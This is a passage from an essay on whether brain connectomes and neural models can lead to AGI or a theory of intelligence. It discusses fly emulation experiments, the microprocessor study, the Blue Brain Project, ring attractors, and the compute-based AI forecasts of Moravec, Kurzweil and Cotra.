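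This is encouraging for work on mammals, since nobody can record every neuron in a mouse. But a few recordings can determine a model only if it includes the right kinds of signal. Randi and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the worm's head, but adjusting the synapses in their model didn't give a good fit.

The approach should also work best when each neuron connects to few others, because there are fewer unknown connection strengths to find. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections without the strengths, retrained the copy on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The typical correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. When the team also supplied rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed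 above 0.9 at every density tested. Good measurements of synaptic strength could therefore be very useful in densely connected circuits.

### A simulated fly that finds its food

Minnick and colleagues' model covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so they could connect it to a simulated body. They kept Shiu's parameters, including the adjusted one. Before adding the body, they tested 15 known pathways. To pass, a pathway had to carry a signal to its target and produce the effect they had specified in advance. The signal also had to disappear in a rewired control, in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but got different partners.

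Seven pathways passed, four failed, and four worked only partly or with help, such as the escape pathway, which needed an electrical synapse added by hand. Pathways generally carried a signal when they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses, although the 2% figure depends on the strength and firing threshold chosen for the model. Two of the seven that passed were steering pathways. They passed by increasing the drive to the legs on one side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly in the opposite direction from a living fly.

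The team then placed 20 simulated flies in nine arenas containing 32 odour sources, many behind walls. The flies differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions.

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired control | 18% |
| Mushroom body removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The mushroom body is a centre for learning about odours. The team also recorded the leg commands of the successful flies and replayed them with the senses disconnected and a slightly different starting direction. The replayed flies reached only 2% of an arena's sources on average, so the model wasn't just producing a walk that happened to pass the food.

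The gap between 95% and 18% is weaker evidence than it looks that the wiring contains the fly's ability to navigate, because the researchers wrote part of that ability themselves. A fixed rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and sets the direction of the turn. The network supplies a number called the valence, which determines whether the fly turns towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. The valence was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 in the rewired control.

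In a smaller arena with three sources, Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 1.44 regardless of the network's activity. The rewired fly then reached an average of 2.55 sources, up from 0.1, and the fly without a mushroom body reached all three. So the experiment shows that the real wiring carries odour signals to the neurons that favour approach. Minnick and colleagues are clear that it doesn't show that the wiring computes where the fly should go.

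The simulated fly also succeeded even though its response to odours was very unrealistic. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom body. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, and the most active cells were nearly the same for both. A fly that responds almost identically to every odour can still find food if it only has to approach whatever it smells.

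The cause was a loop in which two groups of neurons kept exciting each other. Once it started, about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells went on firing after the odour had gone. In the living fly, much of the excitation in this loop passes through electrical synapses, but the model treated all the chemical synapses there as working at full strength. The software had also classified a neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells as excitatory. Correcting that error wasn't enough, but reducing one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength was. A typical odour then activated 6.8% of the cells.

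This correction mattered most for learning. The team added a rule that weakened certain synapses whenever a simulated punishment signal arrived while the Kenyon cells were active. In the original model, the trained fly avoided the odour even if the punishment had come without it, because the Kenyon cells were firing anyway and the network couldn't link the punishment to a smell. In the corrected model, which had weaker synapses, the fly avoided the odour only if the odour and the punishment had occurred together. A model built from a brain map can therefore perform a task well and still be unable to learn properly, which is a risk for anyone hoping to build AGI this way.

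### What a rewired control can show

Researchers use rewired controls to test whether the wiring matters, and the results depend on what they shuffle. In Shiu and colleagues' model, sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the strengths were shuffled. However, such a thorough shuffle would probably break most working circuits. Minnick and colleagues' control is more informative because it preserves each neuron's number of connections. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the fly larva, where the number and strength of connections govern the overall response and the exact wiring governs how inputs reach their targets.

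Training can also hide the effect of the wiring. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, using a decoder trained to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly. Worms don't have circuits for walking on six legs, so the walking must have come mostly from the decoder.

Liu studied a less obvious problem. After tuning a model until the real wiring works, modellers often give the shuffled versions the same parameters. This favours the real wiring even if wiring makes no difference. The same thing happens with two fair dice if someone keeps only the throws in which the first die shows 5 or 6. The first die will average 5.5 and the second 3.5, although neither is better. In Liu's notation, S<sub>R</sub> is the score of the real wiring, S<sub>N</sub> the score of the shuffled wiring and c the score the real model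 must reach. If the two wirings are equally good, the expected difference is still

E[S<sub>R</sub> − S<sub>N</sub> | S<sub>R</sub> ≥ c] ≥ 0

Liu used Lappalainen's visual model to demonstrate the problem. He rotated all its connections by 180 degrees. The rotated network should work almost as well as the original, since it does the same calculation on a rotated image. With a suitable decoder, its error was 5.36, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring. But with the original decoder and parameters, its error rose to 7.01, which is worse than the 5.74 of a network with scrambled connections and the 5.77 from always reporting no motion. Retraining for 20,000 steps narrowed the gap, but the rotated network still had a higher error than the scrambled one.

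He then compared three protocols on a model of the mushroom body that had to learn whether each of 60 odours meant reward or punishment. He tested whether the real connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons help the fly remember, and whether it helps to have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. The table shows how many percentage points more accurately the model remembered with the real wiring than with shuffled wiring.

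| Protocol | Kenyon cell outputs | Separate dopamine signals |
|---|---|---|
| P1: tune the real wiring and give the shuffled wiring the same parameters | +9 | +22 |
| P2: tune each wiring separately | +9 | +40 |
| P3: tune each separately, using only parameters consistent with independent data | −9 | +22 |

Separate dopamine signals gave an advantage under all three protocols. The advantage of the Kenyon cell outputs reversed under P3 because of one parameter, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a subtype called α′β′. This subtype makes up about 18% of all Kenyon cells. With the real wiring, the model learned best when few of the active cells were α′β′, so tuning it for good performance selected a low share. But experiments have found that α′β′ cells are the easiest to excite, which suggests that they should make up more than 18% of the active cells. When Liu imposed that condition,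 the shuffled wiring did better than the real wiring.

Imaging of living flies shows an α′β′ share of about 44%. Near that value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately in only 1 of 120 parameter combinations, while the two shuffled versions did so in 34% and 28%. Real flies can learn, so the model must be missing something or misrepresenting the task, and its results don't show that flies would learn better with shuffled brains. Liu treats the reversal as evidence of a fault in the model, and argues that comparing wirings means little unless the model still works with realistic parameters.

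Liu also tested the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. This circuit keeps a bump of activity at one point on a ring of neurons. The real wiring could hold the bump in 42% of 400 parameter combinations, while two thoroughly rewired versions couldn't hold it in any. This is much more convincing than success at one carefully chosen setting, but it isn't conclusive, because there were no independent data for applying P3. Liu also cites other work in which shuffled wiring could store a heading, though not as a bump on a ring, once every neuron had been trained separately.

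By these standards, Minnick and colleagues' comparison is closest to P1, because both versions of their fly used the same parameters. The bias is probably smaller than usual, since Shiu's team had adjusted only one parameter, for feeding in another fly's brain. But nobody has checked how many odour sources the rewired fly could find with parameters chosen for it.

### From flies to mammals

The fly results are most likely to carry over to mammals for short, strong pathways from the senses to the muscles, such as those behind reflexes. Shiu's and Minnick's models worked best on these pathways. Circuits in which neurons excite each other in loops are harder to model, because a small error in one synapse can grow as the signal goes round. The simulated fly's odour circuit failed in this way, and the mammalian cortex has many such loops.

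In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) modelled the areas of a macaque's cortex involved in vision, using the best available estimates of how many connections link each group of neurons. In most areas of the model, the excitatory neurons in the two deepest layers barely fired, unlike those in a living brain. When the team raised the outside input to these neurons by a few percent, activity across the network jumped to unrealistically high rates. In a mathematical version of the model, an increase of 0.8% was enough to cause the jump.

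The team solved the problem with small changes to particular connections, which they found by requiring the model to be neither silent nor unstable. A synapse-level connectome would give better starting values than the averages they used. But if a 1% change can decide whether a model works, images alone are unlikely to give accurate enough strengths. Modellers will probably also need recordings of activity, and real brains may have ways of keeping themselves stable that these models lack.

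Mammals present other difficulties. Randi and colleagues point out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals, whereas Shiu's and Minnick's models treat each neuron as either excitatory or inhibitory. Schuecker and colleagues expect that differences between individuals will force modellers to describe general connection rules instead of copying one animal's exact wiring.

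The best mammalian data come from MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and matched the wiring of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons with recordings of their activity in the same mouse. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks whose initial connections and layout were based on these data. They did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints, which suggests that cortical wiring may be a useful starting point for learning. The result is much weaker evidence that the wiring determines what a mouse does. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains no complete path from a sense organ to a muscle, so researchers can't test whether it would make a simulated body behave like a mouse.

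A model built from a human connectome would be even harder to test. Shiu and colleagues found their model's mistakes by switching specific types of neurons on and off in living flies, and researchers can't do that throughout a human brain. Someone building AGI could instead find the missing parameters by training the model on intellectual tasks, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with motion detection, but transformers already learn such tasks without a connectome.

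## Whether neural mechanisms can yield a general theory of intelligence

Training a brain model until it works doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. An emulation doesn't require that understanding, and Byrnes argues that brain-inspired AGI requires only part of it. A general theory of intelligence would require more than an understanding of the brain, because it would have to apply to any intelligent system, whatever it is made of.

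### A microprocessor studied like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had already photographed the bare chip and traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. Each transistor responds to its inputs in a known, fixed way, so this wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip exactly. The simulated chip could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

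Jonas and Kording could see the state of every part of the chip at every moment and interfere with any of them. They also already had a good explanation of how it works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes the numbers in its registers (small internal stores) or exchanges data with the rest of the machine. A separate unit does arithmetic, using circuits that add binary digits. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead to this explanation.

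They first imitated lesion studies of patients or animals with brain damage by disabling transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. A researcher applying the logic of lesion studies might conclude that a transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

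No such transistor exists. The parts in question do simple jobs, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if its start-up happens to depend on that job. A different set of games would probably have produced a different list. The other methods also found patterns that were real but easy to misread:

| Method | What it found in the chip | Why it didn't explain much |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
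| Tuning curves, which relate a part's activity to a stimulus | Transistors that seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples they examined had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong patterns across the group | Very simple interactions produced statistics like a brain's |
| Average activity of a region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
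| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some true influences, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | They revealed little about how the chip processes instructions |

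Jonas and Kording admit that they used the methods naively. The lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but games use many operations at once, as most animal behaviour does. They also warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain. Still, most of the differences they list should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small and free of random noise, and its parts are all alike.

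The chip may have been harder to understand than a brain because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program, so no study of the processor's wiring could have found them. Brains store much of what they learn in their synapses, so their wiring should reveal more about particular behaviours. This difference helps less with a theory of general intelligence, which has to describe the machinery that many tasks share, because the methods failed to find that kind of machinery in the chip.

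*Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a reply on the website of Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, proposes working out what each module of the chip does and then using the wiring to fit the modules together. That might satisfy an electrical engineer, but nobody is sure what the brain's modules are or whether the brain has a neat hierarchy. Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists divide the brain into areas mainly by anatomy, that specialists disagree about the divisions, and that for most areas nobody knows how the outputs depend on the inputs.

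### Networks whose every connection is known

The chip experiment is nearly ten years old, and most of its methods were already standard. Artificial neural networks provide a more recent test of how much we can learn from knowing a system's complete structure. Their developers can read every weight, record every unit and repeat any experiment exactly. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how machine-learning researchers have adopted neuroscience's methods to find causal explanations, while neuroscientists have become more interested in prediction.

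Individual units in an artificial neural network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers now train a second network to represent the first network's activity as a large number of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a grammatical role.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This result is much stronger evidence than a lesion that stops a game from starting, because the explanation predicted which wrong answer the change would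 cause.

But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those accounts covered only part of the computation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from complete reverse engineering towards more limited problems with practical uses. In January 2026 Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that researchers understand the mathematics of these systems but lack a "cognitive theory" of them, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

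Knowing every connection therefore allows experiments that can bring understanding, but it isn't enough by itself. Much of the progress came from finding a better unit of description than the single artificial neuron, which suggests that poor methods were part of the problem. Even so, tracing how a model names a state capital falls far short of explaining why the same training also lets it write programs and prove theorems. Neuroscientists with a perfect human connectome would face at least as much work, and they couldn't rerun the brain or edit it at will.

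### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The most ambitious attempt to work upwards from neural mechanisms began in 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. His team planned to simulate a piece of rat cortex from measurements of its cells, then expand the model towards a whole brain. In 2009, Markram told a TED audience that if the project succeeded, he would send a hologram of an emulated brain to appear before them in ten years (Mineault, 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*).

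In 2015 the Blue Brain team published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and some 37 million synapses. It reproduced several findings from living tissue that nobody had deliberately built in. This supported the idea that large-scale activity can emerge from accurate parts, and the team later made the model much larger. The project closed at the end of 2024 without having simulated a whole human brain, and passed its software to a non-profit institute.

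Markram had meanwhile persuaded the European Union to back a much larger version. The Human Brain Project began in 2013 as a ten-year, billion-euro programme involving more than 100 institutions. Its most prominent goal was to simulate rodent and human brains. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its direction and management. Markram lost his leadership of the project the following year, and it turned partly to building shared databases and software. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform of brain atlases and modelling tools.

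In the afterword to a 2014 book of essays, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined a time traveller from 2064 who reports that the simulations proved inaccurate and that the public withdrew its support in the 2020s. The actual backlash came several years earlier than they had imagined.

Mineault blames the unwieldy consortium and Markram's promises, but also the project's reliance on computation. The tools to measure many of the subcellular details didn't exist, and the project never planned to measure them itself. In the same period, the Allen Institute in Seattle set out to catalogue the brain's cell types and connections, and it delivered the datasets it had promised. Comparing the two is a fair way to judge how well they were run, but the Allen Institute had an easier task, because a catalogue can be complete and accurate without explaining anything.

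The Human Brain Project is weak evidence about whether mechanisms can lead to a theory, since it never had the mechanisms. The part that Blue Brain did build is more informative. Reviewers for the journal eLife judged the results of one recent paper solid but thought that the researchers could probably have got them from a much smaller portion of the model. Most of the model's detail therefore did little to explain those results. Matteo Carandini, another contributor to the 2014 book, had predicted that adding every subcellular detail to a huge simulated circuit would probably not reveal what the circuit computes.

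### A theory that matched the wiring

The fly's sense of direction is the best counterexample. Its explanation began with rats. In the 1980s researchers found neurons in the rat's brain that fire when the animal faces a particular way, even in the dark. In the 1990s theorists proposed that a brain could remember its heading with a ring attractor, a network of neurons arranged by preferred direction. Each neuron excites others with similar preferences and inhibits the rest. One common form of the equation is:

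τ dr<sub>i</sub>/dt = −r<sub>i</sub> + f(I<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> w(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) r<sub>j</sub>)

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the firing rate of neuron i, θ<sub>i</sub> is its preferred direction, and I<sub>i</sub> is its input from outside the ring. The constant τ sets how fast rates change, and f stops them from falling below zero. The connection strength w is positive when two neurons prefer similar directions and negative when they don't. With suitable strengths, activity settles into a single bump.

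Because w depends only on the difference between two directions, a bump that is stable at north is equally stable at east. The ring can therefore store any heading. To keep the heading up to date, it needs additional neurons to push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise as the animal turns.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman observed this in flies walking on a ball in a virtual arena. A single bump of activity moved around a ring-shaped structure in the brain as the fly turned, and it kept tracking turns in darkness. Two years later, Jayaraman's group used light to create a second bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared, as expected if the neurons compete. That year two teams also identified neurons that push the bump around the ring. These neurons become more active during turns and connect back to the ring one step along. Connectomes later revealed the detailed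 wiring, including inhibitory neurons suited to limiting activity to a single bump.

Theorists also had to improve the theory to account for the wiring. Many models had assumed large numbers of neurons, because a bump in a small ring tends to get stuck at a few headings, but the fly has only about 50 main heading neurons. In 2024, Marcella Noorman and colleagues showed mathematically that even a very small ring can hold any heading if its connection strengths are tuned precisely.

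Several circumstances made this success possible. A heading is a single angle that experimenters can measure from outside the animal. About twenty years before anyone saw the fly's bump, theorists had worked out what a suitable circuit would need. The fly's neurons form a physical ring, and geneticists can switch particular types of them on and off. Nobody has a comparably precise theory of how a person plans a holiday or understands a joke, and experimenters can't measure the current state of a plan from outside the person.

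The heading circuit is also the best reason to think that studying mechanisms can lead to general principles. Heading neurons in mammals don't lie in an anatomical ring, yet recordings from mice show that their combined activity traces out a ring of possible states. The same explanation seems to apply to flies and mice, whose ancestors separated more than 500 million years ago. They share an algorithm and the pattern of activity it requires, but a detailed list of the fly's synapses would not have predicted where the heading neurons are in a mouse's brain.

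### Predicting the brain without explaining it

Neuroscientists have no theory as good as the ring attractor for most of the brain. Rather than wait for one, some train foundation models, large networks that can adapt to many tasks, to predict the brain's activity. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained on recordings from mice watching action films. The model can predict how the neurons will respond to images the mice haven't seen.

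Meta's TRIBE v2 does something similar for people at a much coarser scale. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes training the model on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI scans from 720 people. It predicts brain responses to unfamiliar films, sounds and text, including in people it was not trained on, several times more accurately than the older linear models.

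Stanford announced a larger effort, the Digital Brain Project, on 2 November 2026. It plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026). That is around 140 hours per person, about a hundred times as much as in Meta's dataset. Its backers include the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford hasn't disclosed the budget.

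The plan has ten rounds of experiments, each adding an area of mental function to one model. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will do this in two kinds of scanner, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine locates brain activity to within about a millimetre, and wearable magnetic sensors time it to the millisecond. The team will test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other laboratories' data, and will compare it with simpler models.

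The boldest part of Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) is its "super-resolution" hypothesis. If a model has to match the precise location of brain activity, its precise timing and people's behaviour all at once, the team expects it to become more detailed than any of its data, perhaps as detailed as recordings from inside the brain. This will be difficult because very different patterns among the tens of thousands of cells in a cubic millimetre of human cortex can produce the same average signal. Even Lappalainen's fly models, which had the correct wiring and a shared task, gave different predictions for which direction of motion one neuron preferred. Stanford's model will have no wiring diagram to narrow the possibilities. Electrode recordings from surgical patients could at least test some of its predictions.

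Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated such models in The Journal of Neuroscience that month. They disagreed about whether models that predict brain activity will help to explain it, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Several teams have bet tens of millions of dollars that prediction will keep improving with more data, as it did for language models.

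In January, Brunton had argued in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the brain's circuits make sense only in relation to the body they control, because the brain receives all its information through the body and acts only through muscles and other organs. The fly's heading circuit supports this argument well, since the neurons that shift the bump of activity respond to the animal's turns. The argument is weaker for a general theory of intelligence, since language models do intellectual work without a body.

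Supporters of predictive models think the brain may be too complicated for the tidy theories scientists prefer. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* makes this case and cites protein folding, which AI learned to predict after traditional methods had made little progress. This is a good precedent for medicine, where an accurate forecast of how a brain will respond to treatment would be valuable even without an explanation. It is a weaker precedent for theory, because biologists wanted to know a protein's shape for its own sake, while few people want a predicted brain scan except for some other purpose.

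A better argument is that some models trained on one animal's neural activity can help predict another's, or can transfer between related brain areas and tasks. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that brains must therefore share something like an alphabet and a grammar of neural activity. If so, the models have learned regularities that a theory could describe, but someone would still have to extract them. Pavlick also objects that explaining one black box with another leaves scientists with two things they don't understand.

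The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that a scientific explanation compresses a large amount of data into something people can apply to a new problem. Its example is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for a choice builds up until it reaches a threshold. Psychologists used this model to study simple perceptual decisions, and it later explained why the firing of certain neurons ramps up before a decision.

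The essay also draws on a 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. The transformer predicted the planets' paths accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to estimate the forces between the bodies, its estimates implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. It had learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law. A brain model could likewise predict brain scans without representing anything like the brain's own algorithm.

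Experimenters can test models of the brain more rigorously by using them to control neurons as well as predict their activity. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) compared several leading models that seemed to predict activity in the monkey's visual system equally well. Researchers used each model to design images that should drive neurons to chosen levels of firing, then showed the images to monkeys, and found that some models did better than others. Control is a better test than prediction because it takes the models beyond the images on which they agree. But a network that passes this test is not necessarily any easier to understand.

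Toneva suggests using AI models as biologists use mice, altering and studying them in the hope that the results carry over. This seems the most sensible use for a predictive model, because researchers could try thousands of experiments on it in a day and then check the most revealing ones in people or animals. Like Blue Brain's researchers, they would still need to know what question to ask.

### Is the difficulty one of principle or of method?

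Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, sorts AI projects by what they try to share with the human mind: its structure, behaviour, capabilities, functions or principles. He argues that a theory tied to the brain's structure may turn out to describe human biology instead of intelligence in general. For example, people can hold only about four items in working memory. That might reflect something any intelligent system needs, or it might just be a limit of human neurons. Even experiments that fully explained how neurons produce the limit wouldn't show which is true.

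Wang prefers to start from a principle, and defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition could apply to a person, a crow or a computer, and it excludes programs that only follow fixed instructions. But it is so broad that it gives engineers little guidance on what to build. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, is based on it and has not come close to transformers at general intellectual work. Starting from a principle also risks leaving out something essential, although researchers who start from the brain risk copying irrelevant details.

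His objection is sound, because nobody can tell from one kind of brain which of its features intelligence requires. But neuroscience can still contribute to a general theory, since researchers can compare the brain with other systems. Temporal-difference learning, for example, seems to occur in both machines and dopamine neurons, which makes it a much better candidate for a general principle than an idea known only from neurons. Capable AI systems make such comparisons easier than they were when the brain was the only example of broad intellectual ability.

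The obstacle to explaining particular abilities looks more like one of method. The ring attractor shows that a neural mechanism can have a short and accurate explanation, and researchers are slowly finding explanations for some of what language models do. Other abilities may have no such explanation. Jonas and Kording note that if the brain is simple, people can guess a model and correct it until it is right, but if it isn't, the guessing may never converge. The crab's stomach circuit, for example, still has no full explanation.

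Researchers won't be able to tell in advance from a larger connectome which abilities are like the fly's tracking of its heading and which are like the crab's control of its stomach. They will have to propose explanations of planning, or of learning from a few examples, that are precise enough to be proven wrong, and then test them in several kinds of brain and machine.

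## What forecasts based on the brain have got right and wrong

A forecaster who needs only a figure for the brain's computing power doesn't have to wait for anyone to explain planning. Since the 1970s, several people have used such figures to predict when machines will think as well as people. They compare the compute a human-level machine would need with the compute available, then work out how long growth will take to close the gap. If available compute doubles every D years:

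waiting time = D × log<sub>2</sub>(compute required ÷ compute available)

Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as much compute as today's computers offer to match the brain. Closing that gap takes about ten doublings, or 20 years if each takes two years. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by less than seven years, which helps explain why forecasters have named dates despite so much uncertainty about the brain.

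### Moravec's computers and robots

Hans Moravec started making these forecasts when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow for simple robot vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, while Moravec thought the 
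field lacked computing speed. His first estimate for the brain was 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, a million times what AI researchers then had.

In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate the whole brain's computing power at 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and $1,000 computers by about 2030. Both forecasts were good, if anything too cautious. Several supercomputers had passed 10<sup>13</sup> by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech did it with 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. A single RTX 4090 graphics card now runs at eight times 10<sup>13</sup>. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate".

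Moravec's forecast for 2010 was about hardware, though critics often count the absence of human-level AI that year as his failure. In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, he expected robots to reason like people between 2030 and 2040. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that the first supercomputers that were fast enough wouldn't produce AI, because nobody would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10<sup>14</sup> and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

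His timetable for robots has been much less accurate. He expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to have about a reptile's brainpower, 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, and to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Computers passed that speed long ago, but no robot can cook like that yet. He also expected reasoning programs to get their everyday knowledge from robots' models of their surroundings. Language models got much of it from text instead, and they became good at mathematics before robots became good at housework.

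These failures count against Moravec's broader claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. His evidence came mostly from robot vision, where a robot could follow a white line with a million instructions a second and a road with a hundred million. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether this meant that the field should give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. AI companies later concentrated their computing power in a few enormous projects, and this worked well for language.

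Moravec's brain figure covered only the computing power needed to run a finished system. In 1998 he also suggested that factories might train robots' software on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into every robot. Companies now produce language models in a similar way, but he didn't account for the computing power needed for training when he forecast dates.

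### Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing in about twenty years, and acknowledged that it was more controversial whether the software would exist. Elsewhere he gave the year as 2023. The RTX 4090, released in 2022, cost more than $1,000 and ran at 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at standard precision. His hardware forecast was therefore too optimistic by a factor of at least 240.

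His forecast for AI may turn out much better. He predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". With three years left, that is a serious possibility. But if it happens, it won't confirm his calculation of when $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has, because AI companies spent billions of dollars on data centres full of chips.

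Kurzweil also predicted a "Singularity" in 2045, in which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second. The world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year it would add 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second, about the capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations a second, and the computing capacity added each year would be a billion times that of all human brains.

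That would require the computing power a dollar buys to double every five or six months from the early 2030s. Kurzweil defends such rapid growth with his "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of technology speeds up the development of the next. Even if he is right about hardware, the argument doesn't establish what those computers could do.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the most careful forecast of this kind. She included the cost of training, and estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably have to be about as capable as a person. Cotra warned that many of her numbers were still changing.

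The blogger Scott Alexander explains Ajeya Cotra's method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She took 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s as the brain's computing power, from Carlsmith's report, and assumed that a machine would need ten times as much because engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolution's. She then used trends in machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train a neural network of that size. The estimate depends heavily on the "horizon", or how long the network must wait to learn whether its actions worked. A gambler at a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years.

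She also made three estimates that don't depend on the size of the network, and gave each of her six "anchors" a weight:

| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10<sup>24</sup>, before adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
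| Human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| All of animal evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 30 years, uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals and 10<sup>5</sup> FLOP/s per animal, which treats every animal as a tiny worm. The genome anchor treats human DNA as a program with 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> adjustable parameters, which evolution trained with a very long horizon.

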